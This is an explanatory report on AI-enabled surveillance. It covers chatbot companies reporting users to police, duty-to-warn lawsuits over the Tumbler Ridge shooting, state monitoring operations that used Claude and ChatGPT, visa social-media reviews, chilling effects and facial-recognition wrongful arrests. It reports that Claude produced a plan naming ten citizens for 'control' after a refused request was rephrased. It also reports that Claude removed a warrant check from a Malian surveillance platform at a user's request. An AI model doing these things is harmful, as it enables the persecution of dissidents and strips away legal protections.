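The second case began on 26 September 2026, when a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she said she had got a new gun. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic reported the chat and deputies arrested her at home. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic has not commented publicly on the case. She was charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

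The alleged offence in the Florida arrest is the threat itself, not the shooting that might have followed, so the arrest does not fit the strict definition of pre-crime. But people normally make threats to someone they want to frighten, and the woman arrested was writing to a chatbot. Florida's law covers a written threat sent in any way that lets another person view it, so the case may depend on whether writing to a chatbot counts. Anthropic's monitoring could help the prosecution, because it means another person could read what she wrote.

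In the third case, a man told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, which cites reporting by The San Francisco Standard, Anthropic told the San Francisco police that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic". The police did not arrest him, and prosecutors did not charge him. He told The Standard that he had been joking.

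Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing internal policy. A company can defend this on privacy grounds, since officers should normally have to persuade a judge before they read someone's private conversations. But Anthropic had already disclosed a paraphrase of the most damaging part. "In his sights" and "going to kill everyone" are different threats, and an officer who had only the second could not tell how seriously to take the first. The Border Patrol's tips caused a similar problem, because the officer who stopped Kyle Olson had only an analyst's summary.

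Like the known Border Patrol stops, these cases are not a fair sample. The first two became public because they led to detention, and the third because a newspaper found the man.

### The duty to warn

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a consultant's analysis of the filings, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court. Families had filed seven in April. On 2 September, people present at the shooting filed thirty more, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, but has not named a sum.

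Its first claim is that OpenAI should have warned the police. The claim builds on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

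The argument for extending this duty is strong where a company's employees have read the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers had read the messages in June 2025, and a phone call would have taken almost no effort, so the province does not need to argue that OpenAI should have found a threat among billions of messages. Confidentiality is also a weaker reason for an AI company to stay silent than for a therapist, whose patients might stop talking and lose their treatment if they expected to be reported.

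But a therapist has met the patient and is trained to judge danger, while a reviewer sees only text. *Tarasoff* also involved an identifiable victim. In 1980 the same court refused to hold a county liable for releasing a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then did. If the June conversations named no target, that ruling will be an obstacle for the province. Telling the police may also not be enough, since the police in *Tarasoff* knew about the threat.

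Sharma points out that no court has yet applied the duty to an AI company. A lawyer's newsletter also calls the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real (kylaleelawyer, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*). OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada, arguing that most of the witnesses and evidence are in British Columbia (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province has had to sue without seeing the full conversations, which its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

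Another of the province's eight claims alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. If courts accept this, a company that promises to look for danger may face more liability than one that never looks. A duty that applies only to conversations employees have read could also discourage monitoring, because a company could reduce its liability by reading fewer of them.

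### Who should set the threshold

Legislators could avoid this problem by writing the reporting rule themselves. Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that no institution should set its own reporting standard when public safety is at risk. She notes that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, but AI companies have no comparable duty. The Government of British Columbia (2026) has also called for national rules with clear reporting thresholds. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University memo (Owen and Hayes, 2026), urges Canada to bring chatbots under its planned online harms law.

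A duty to report could also lead AI companies to report too much. US regulators punish banks for failing to report, which helps explain why banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year. A similar rule for chatbots could raise the number of referrals from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In the worked example above, a company that sent the police every flag would report a million innocent people along with 990 planners, and officers would struggle to tell them apart.

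AI companies already have reasons to report too much. A missed attack can bring dozens of lawsuits and months of bad publicity, while a mistaken report does the company little harm because the person reported may never learn who sent the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told The San Francisco Standard that he had some sympathy for Anthropic because of the liability it would face if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also said that as AI companies "become more hated", they will feel more pressure to report people who should not be targets.

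Companies have one good reason to keep the detailed criteria secret. The Tumbler Ridge shooter learned how to disguise her requests, reportedly from ChatGPT, and a published list of triggers would help others do the same. But companies could, without helping users evade detection, disclose whether a threat without a target can lead to a report, whether they send the police whole conversations, and how often their referrals prove unfounded. People who use a chatbot as a diary could then take the risk of being reported into account when deciding what to write.

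According to Giansante, Canadian officials have discussed having independent experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations before anyone tells the police. This would take the final decision away from a company that worries about lawsuits. It would also let more strangers read private conversations, some of them under arrangements made with a government. The experts' access would therefore need to be limited to cases that company reviewers were seriously considering for referral. The experts also could not have corrected a case like the second Tumbler Ridge account if nobody had flagged it.

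### Protests, persons of interest and a job advert

In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. His main evidence comes from a podcast, a statement to The Wall Street Journal and a job advert.

| Evidence | What it describes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast from 2025 with two Anthropic security managers | Samdesk, a risk-detection company, warned that a protest near a travelling executive would start early | How often this happens, and whether anyone recorded who was protesting |
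| Anthropic's statement to the Journal, July 2026 | A "person-of-interest process" tracks worrying behaviour over time | Who qualifies, how many people it covers and how anyone gets off the list |
| Job advert, August 2026 | An intelligence specialist will track and investigate threats, among them terrorism, crime and activism | Whether lawful activism is enough to start an investigation |

In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said that Samdesk had given about an hour's notice. His team used that time to change the executive's route and arrange for a service entrance at the hotel. The advertised job, which pays between $180,000 and $230,000, includes gathering public information on "specific threats, actors, and events".

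Boguslaw calls all this a "pre-crime" approach. The term is his, although an Anthropic security manager said on the podcast that the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" threat management. The evidence does not describe an algorithm that scores people or forecasts who will commit a crime. Samdesk's alert concerned a time and a place, and taking an executive through a side door is not action against anyone. Common Dreams, retelling the story, linked the pre-crime approach to the advertised job, but the passages Boguslaw quotes from the advert do not mention prediction.

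The label "pre-crime" fits the person-of-interest process better. Anthropic told the Journal that tracking people lets it "catch escalation patterns early", which means judging that someone may become more dangerous than they are now. If the company then reports a person who has not yet made a criminal threat, and the police act on the report, that is pre-crime. Boguslaw's article does not show that this has happened. By Anthropic's account, the man with the rifle had already threatened to kill people.

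Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. AI companies do face real threats. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside because of a suspected threat from a man who had been involved with an anti-AI protest group. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. These events came before the statement to the Journal and the job advert, and largely explain why an AI company would want to investigate threats. They do not explain the protest alert, which Ellison said happened the year before the podcast.

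Large companies in many industries hire people to watch for disruption near their offices and executives, and the manager on the podcast recommended the approach for "high-value targets in any industry". Little is public about whether OpenAI, Google or Meta keep similar lists of people, so Anthropic may just be the AI company whose employees have talked about it most. But OpenAI's warning to its staff shows that it also assesses individuals it considers dangerous.

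Boguslaw sees a contradiction with Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. But following a protest near a hotel is far smaller in scale than analysing the movements of a whole population. The criticism is more persuasive about the word "activism" in the advert. Listing it beside terrorism and crime treats political opposition as a threat, and the company could have written "violence by activists" if it meant only that.

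### When the company is the target

The Journal also reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents reported to the police. This shows that the list included some dangerous people, but not how many harmless people it also included. Several matches would be impressive on a list of 20, but on a list of 2,000 they would mean that nearly everyone tracked had no known link to a reported incident. If Anthropic made those reports itself, the overlap is also weaker evidence that the tracking works, because the company chose both whom to track and whom to report, and its security staff were more likely to notice a worrying remark from somebody they were already watching.

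Anyone may report a threat to the police, and nobody expects a frightened person to be neutral. But an AI company, unlike an ordinary victim, can search the private writing of millions of people for hostility towards itself and decide which words the police see. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic employed the people at risk, judged how serious the threat was and held the only record of what the man had written. It had a legitimate interest in its employees' safety, but also an interest in erring on the side of reporting him.

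The man's messages were about a rifle and a named person, so most companies would probably have called the police. The harder cases are likely to involve users who say someone should stop an AI company, or who ask where its executives will be speaking. A protester, a journalist and an attacker could all ask that question. A reviewer whose colleagues have recently faced a petrol bomb may struggle to give a stranger the benefit of the doubt.

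AI companies could reduce this conflict of interest by referring threats against their staff to a reviewer they do not employ, except when the danger is too immediate to wait. If the reviewer agreed that the police should know, the company could give officers the user's exact words and the surrounding messages, including the chatbot's replies, so that they could tell a threat from a bad joke before visiting anyone.

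## Monitoring speech and protest, and the objection from political dissent

OpenAI and Anthropic scan conversations mainly for signs of violence. Police and security agencies monitor social media, and some look for opinions or plans to protest. A program that searches for murder plots makes a mistake when it flags a joke, but one that flags a government's critics may be doing what its operators want. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, observes that most criticism of mass surveillance has assumed it would work badly. The objection from political dissent, however, grows stronger as the technology improves.

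### From a post to a file on its author

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how this monitoring works in operations that used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Monitoring starts with collecting data. One Chinese operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria copied messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels.

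The operators then need to tie anonymous accounts to names, and a wrong match attributes one person's opinions to another. Ball explains that someone who connects a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or logs in to a delivery service through X, may create a record that links the account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Agencies can buy such records. An Iranian unit used Claude to build a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that harvested people's identities from social networks.

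Next, software classifies the posts by topic, sentiment or political leaning. An account that Anthropic links to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. It asked for each author's location, demographic group and politics, with a confidence rating for every answer. Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, while the system was still a pilot.

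The last step is to produce a summary that an official can act on. Two Iranian units supplied data to a shared system called Arman. Each person's file in it held a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action".

### What a language model adds to a keyword search

Older monitoring tools mostly searched for keywords. A list that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 included "pork", "cloud" and "Mexico". A search for "attack" returns football reports and misses anyone who avoids the word. A language model can process a whole post and its replies, in many languages, and will often recognise a joke or a euphemism. An analyst can also use it to search for things no keyword captures, such as people who seem to be losing faith in the government.

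Examining posts with a language model is far cheaper than hiring people to read them. Suppose an agency wants to examine 500 posts by each of 100,000 people. At ten seconds a post, human readers would need about 139,000 hours, or about 70 working years. At $25 an hour, that would cost about $3.5 million, or $35 per person. If a small language model cost 20 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and each post were 100 tokens long, processing them all would cost $1,000, or one cent per person.

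In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. Governments may still watch the same kinds of people, but a drop in cost from $35 to one cent per person lets an agency include every member of a dissident community instead of choosing which ones are worth the money. The people profiled in Anthropic's cases range from Catholic cardinals to an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

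### Thousands of investigations from one office

Anthropic reports that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs, once many teams of analysts, is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its users had Claude fill in templates on religious leaders and members of the Chinese diaspora. Each template covered the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and a *zhuashou* ("grab handle"), meaning something the authorities could use as leverage.

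Anthropic doesn't define "investigation", and some of the investigations may have been short digests. At 3,000 a month, one full-time analyst would have about three and a half minutes for each, and ten analysts would have about 35 minutes. Hardly anyone could check the model's work at that speed, so a false claim about a scandal could easily stay in someone's file.

### Ten people named for "control"

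A separate group of Chinese accounts did "stability maintenance", the officials' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One user, apparently a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications.

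The operations tried to identify citizens likely to file official complaints, so that officials could intercept them beforehand. This resembles pre-crime, except that the predicted act is legal, since China has government offices for receiving petitions. Anthropic does not report whether the police acted against any of the ten.

A local state security bureau also used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. The bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. City police need the same details to close roads, and organisers often supply them, but they can also help a foreign security service find out which exiles took part.

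### Mali's dossier on any phone number

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards and infer secret meetings. It can also flag people for using encryption or a VPN (a service that hides what someone does online), though journalists and opposition politicians have good reasons to use both.

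A language model in the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped further work with Claude but did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the agency's own computers with other models.

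Claude therefore built the Malian system but did not read anyone's messages for it. This exposes a weakness in the company's safeguards, because a request for database software can look harmless. Claude also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of the tools they used for it.

### Earlier cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who were promoting a tool meant to find online calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code and sales material. The code mostly called for a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download.

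OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of journeys by "high-risk" people, a term the proposal didn't define. It would start from an ethnic group, unlike the Border Patrol's software, which at least starts from how someone drives.

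OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the largest operation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement uploaded status reports on a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. According to one report, the campaign had 300 operators in a single province, who had tried Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 for monitoring and profiling. Another report described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

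OpenAI could match some of the user's claims to real online activity, but not most of the others. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. Both companies see only what people type into their own products and choose which cases to publish, so nobody can estimate from their reports how common the practice is. A security service that has always used downloaded models would not appear in the reports. Both companies found these operations by monitoring users' conversations, which worries people who confide in chatbots.

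### Student visas and "AI-assisted reviews"

Since 2019 nearly all applicants for US visas have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Three unions later sued, saying that independent sources had confirmed "AI-assisted reviews" of online activity, according to FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs*. Neither Axios nor FedScoop explains how the software decides that someone supports Hamas.

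In the best-documented case, the government relied on human analysts and a website to select names. At a trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 people, most of them listed by Canary Mission, an anonymous site that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists. The analysts wrote between 100 and 200 reports. The government did not need AI to find critics who were already listed, though AI may have played a larger role in other cases.

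Between January and August 2025, the State Department revoked more than 6,000 student visas. It attributed about 4,000 of these revocations to crimes and 200 to 300 to support for terrorism, so far fewer than 6,000 students lost a visa for something they said. Those who did include Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University. She lost her visa after she co-wrote an opinion article in the student newspaper, and immigration officers held her for about six weeks.

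### AAUP v. Rubio and the cases that followed

The trial was part of a case the Knight Institute brought for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and other academics against Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* describes the history of the case. On 30 September 2025, Judge William Young held that officials had violated the First Amendment when, in order to chill pro-Palestinian speech, they arrested, detained and sought to deport noncitizens over such protest. The College Fix reported that he also found the officials' immediate intention was never to deport every pro-Palestinian noncitizen. The two findings are consistent because a few public arrests can frighten thousands of other people.

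In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also protected members of the groups that had sued. If the government acted against a member's immigration status, a court would presume retribution unless clear evidence showed otherwise, according to AIP's *International students and freedom of speech, 2*. The appeals court has suspended this protection, and the parties are waiting for an oral argument date.

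The ACLU's *AAUP v Rubio Amicus Brief* (2026) asks the appeals court to consider people's right to keep their associations private. A remedy for members helps only those who can show their membership, and doing so may identify them to the agencies they fear.

On 28 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise ruled for Stanford's student newspaper in *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026). According to the Student Press Law Center's *Stanford Daily wins suit against targeting of international student speech* (2026), she found the government's enforcement scheme unconstitutional because it punished particular viewpoints and was too vague for people to know what it covered.

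Rubio relies on a 1952 immigration statute that allows the deportation of noncitizens whose presence could have serious foreign policy consequences, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. Each side can cite Supreme Court precedent. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Court said noncitizens living in the country have freedom of speech, but in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), it allowed the deportation of former Communist Party members. AAUP (2026) argues on appeal that the right to political speech applies even in deportation cases.

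Both rulings concern punishment for speech and do not forbid officials from reading posts. The unions' lawsuit challenges the monitoring itself. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss it in October 2026, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He has not yet decided whether the monitoring is lawful.

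### Contracts to watch social media

The State Department, ICE and Customs and Border Protection all have contracts for tools that collect and analyse social media posts, FedScoop reports. In September 2025 ICE agreed to pay $5.7 million for software from Zignal Labs, which claims in its marketing to analyse more than eight billion posts a day. The following month Wired described plans for nearly 30 contractors to search social media around the clock for leads on people ICE wanted to find.

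An officer could use the same subscription to find a fugitive who has posted a photograph of his new street, which is ordinary police work, or to look for everyone who posted about an ICE raid. The contract does not show what officers search for, so the public would learn of the second use only from search records, a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

### Plate-reader searches around protests

Outsiders rarely see such records, but EFF examined logs of more than 12 million Flock searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, including the nationwide "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump. Delaware's state police also searched for members of an animal-rights group.

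Some searches concerned possible crimes that police should investigate, including threats against protesters. In others, the officer's stated reason was little more than "protest". Even 1,000 searches would be less than 0.01% of the total, so the logs are not evidence that watching protests is a main use of the network. But the count excludes any search in which an officer looked up cars parked near a rally and entered only "investigation" as the reason.

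### Membership lists that nobody has to hand over

The leading case on association is *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama demanded the names and addresses of the civil-rights organisation's members in the state, and a judge fined the NAACP $100,000 for refusing. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NAACP. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Private citizens did much of this harm, but the Court held the state responsible because its demand would have exposed more members to the same treatment.

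The NAACP could protect its members because Alabama had to ask it for its membership list. Software can now compile much of an organisation's membership list from social media follows, group chats and records of cars parked near meetings, and the organisation may never find out. The compiled list will also include journalists, relatives and opponents who came to argue.

The Court has also protected anonymous speakers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and called anonymity a shield from the tyranny of the majority. The ruling stops a state from requiring a name on a leaflet, but it does not clearly stop an agency from using purchased data to identify the author of an anonymous post.

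### Why it is hard to sue over being watched

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged an Army program that kept files on lawful civilian protest. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4, holding that they had to show a specific harm or the threat of one, and that being discouraged from speaking by the mere existence of surveillance was not enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls lost because they could not prove it, a requirement that makes secret monitoring the hardest kind to challenge.

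Requiring a concrete injury is sensible, because otherwise anyone who disliked a government program could ask a judge to stop it. But the rule works badly for surveillance, because people who stay silent out of fear avoid the punishment that would let them sue.

The recent cases got past this problem because the government had announced what it was doing and had arrested people. Wise, as quoted in The Almanac, accepted that the newspaper's reporters had "an actual and well-founded fear" and had censored themselves because of it. Hellerstein likewise found that the unions could sue on behalf of their members and for harm to themselves. The unions had sent him the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, a case about a state's demand for the names of donors to anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Conservative and liberal groups have the same interest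 in keeping supporters' names from a hostile government. US citizens whose posts an agency merely reads still face the obstacle in *Laird*.

### Threat categories that cover lawful opinions

EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for the unions, lists views that officials have said they will act against. These views include "hostile attitudes" towards American culture or institutions, threats to "our way of life", and comments "making light of" the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A person could fit any of these descriptions without breaking a law. US law generally protects even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed.

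Broad wording also appears in rules that cover citizens. A September 2025 presidential memorandum on political violence lists anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender" among the ideas behind such violence. Its stated target is violence, and investigators need to understand motives. But if they use these ideas to decide whom to watch, they will mostly find people who are not violent, because such opinions are common and political violence is rare. Anthropic's job advert, which listed activism beside terrorism, could lead to the same mistake.

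Language models make vague categories easier to use. A reader can see what a keyword list covers, but an instruction to find "hostile attitudes" leaves the criteria to the model. A different model, or a slightly different instruction, could flag different people. A student writing a post can't know what will be flagged, so the safe course is to avoid the subject.

### Evidence that people go quiet

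A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because somebody may be watching. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things that people did not do.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance as a natural experiment. Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Views fell by about 20% after the disclosures, and the trend changed from rising to falling. The study measured people's behavior but not their reasons for it. The Boston Marathon bombing happened two months before the disclosures, so fading interest in terrorism could explain part of the fall.

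Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) reports an experiment with 255 people. Some read a reminder that the government monitors online activity, and all then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made some participants, chiefly those who considered surveillance justified, less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular. The experiment supports a causal claim better than Penney's study does, but it measured only what people said they would do about a single post.

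Other research suggests that the effect can be small or brief. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that the public's behaviour had hardly changed. The Snowden disclosures involved no visible punishment of people for what they read, so this finding may be weak evidence about the effect of a program that revokes visas.

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, studied purchases of facial-recognition systems by local governments in China, where the state does punish protest. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. This is strong evidence that surveillance reduced protest, although the study cannot show how much of the reduction came from people staying home out of fear and how much from police preventing protests.

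In the United States, the unions surveyed their own members. EFF, which represents the unions, reports that members most often changed what they posted when it criticized the Trump administration. One member was too afraid of the surveillance to report unpaid wages. The survey cannot establish how common such fears are, because worried members may have been more likely to answer and the unions wanted evidence for a lawsuit. Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* reports that witnesses in *AAUP v. Rubio* testified to similar self-censorship. Overall, the research makes it likely that surveillance silences some people, particularly where they have seen others punished, but gives no reliable estimate of how many.

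### Public posts, large crowds and real threats

Defenders of monitoring reply that the posts are public, and that police may fairly take notice when someone announces a plan to burn down a courthouse. But the writer's name may not be public, and a file linking years of posts to an address is not public either. According to the unions' lawsuit, the government has also made people who reapply for visas set their profiles to public and has counted refusal against them. If so, it cannot justify reading those posts by saying that people chose to publish them.

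Police also need to plan for crowds. If 50,000 people are coming to a march, somebody has to close streets, arrange ambulances and keep hostile groups apart. Police therefore have a good reason to estimate how many people will come and when. They rarely need names to do this, so they could count posts about an event without storing which accounts posted them.

The strongest reply is that some people post real threats in public. Before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, people openly discussed storming the building and bringing weapons. *Planned in Plain Sight* (2023), a report by the majority staff of a Senate committee, found that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had received many such warnings and failed to assess them properly or pass them on. A language model might have helped sort them, but the agencies already had warnings about violence at a named place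 on a known date and could have acted on those without keeping files on people who merely supported the protesters' cause.

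## From flag to arrest, and the due process objection

Before a flag leads to an arrest, a person has to receive it, decide what to check and write an account of it. If the police want a warrant, a judge has to approve it based on that account. Each step is a chance to catch a mistake. The best evidence on how often people use these chances comes from face recognition, because lawsuits by people arrested after wrong matches have made the paperwork public.

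### How one match led to a warrant

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, where someone had used fake identity cards to commit bank fraud. Lipps says she has never been on a plane. Her name came from the police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case and ran the fake cards through face recognition. They use Clearview AI, which has billions of photos scraped from the internet, according to a CNN report carried by KION.

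MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the West Fargo police then passed on the name, although they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the suspect for the face search. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that the photo on a fake card may not show the person using it, so even a correct match could have led to the wrong woman.

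Lipps spent more than five months in custody. Her case ended on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she was shopping in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Her lawsuit alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

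Warnings about a match can also disappear as people pass it along. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank's fraud investigator sent a suspect's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told the police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. To two other counties, the investigator wrote only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams.

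Officers who act on a Border Patrol tip, an ELITE lead or a chatbot company's referral often receive a similarly bare conclusion.

### What a face search returns

A face search starts with a probe image, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, designed so that two photos of the same person produce similar strings. It then compares this string with the one for each photo in a database and returns the closest matches, ranked by similarity. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is the wrong person.

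An agency can set a minimum similarity score for matches, but a search of a large enough database will still return look-alikes. Suppose a stranger's photo passes the minimum once in a million comparisons. A search of 100,000 photos would then return a stranger's photo about one time in ten. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) describes federal databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images. At that rate, a search of all of them would return about 1,200 photos of strangers.

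Choosing from such a list is difficult. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues gave people candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. The participants made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners, whose training few detectives have, outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

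### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgment or other evidence. It makes the usual assurance that a human reviews every match less convincing. The ACLU (2024) argues that human review often makes face recognition errors worse, partly because of automation bias.

John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin tested the effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw only the faces, while others were also told, in a label, that a computer or another person had judged the pair to be the same person or different people. The labels moved ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers who saw labels distinguished matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as the others did, but a "same" label made them accept less resemblance as a match.

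Labels attributed to a person had as much influence as labels attributed to a computer, even though the volunteers trusted people less at this task. A detective who hears "this is him" from a colleague may therefore be swayed as easily as one who gets a match from software. The volunteers had nothing at stake, so the size of the effect could differ in a police station. An easy precaution would be to have a second person compare the photos without knowing which one the software or the first detective chose.

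An eyewitness can repeat the software's mistake. If police put a look-alike in a photo line-up with people who resemble the suspect less, the witness will probably pick the look-alike. That choice isn't independent evidence, because it rests on the same resemblance as the software's match. An ACLU (2024) court brief calls such an identification inherently suggestive, and Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to tainted line-ups.

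### The known wrongful arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler named 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match. By June there were 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Two later reports, about a man in Kentucky and another in Jacksonville, Florida, appear to bring the count to 17. Most of those arrested were Black, and several studies have found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people.

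| Person | Time in custody | Evidence that pointed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams | Six months | Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and police ignored another name on a fraudulent cheque |
| Angela Lipps | More than five months | Bank records placed her in Tennessee |
| Jalil Richardson | Nearly three months | Time sheets showed him at work in North Carolina |
| Nijeer Parks | 10 days | Police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results |
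| Robert Dillon | One night | A search of plate readers found no trace of his car near the crime |

Most of these checks required little effort, and some only a phone call. Common Dreams reports that Richardson, whom Jacksonville police suspected of stealing a car, complained that nobody had tried to find out whether he was even in Florida. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him* reports that he lost his home and job as well as his freedom.

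In Dillon's case, police had already done some checking. They suspected him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. A restaurant employee had said the suspect was a "regular". The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out the poor quality of the probe image, the plate-reader result, Dillon's denial and the physical differences between him and the suspect. Without that information, the judge would have been less able to catch a mistake.

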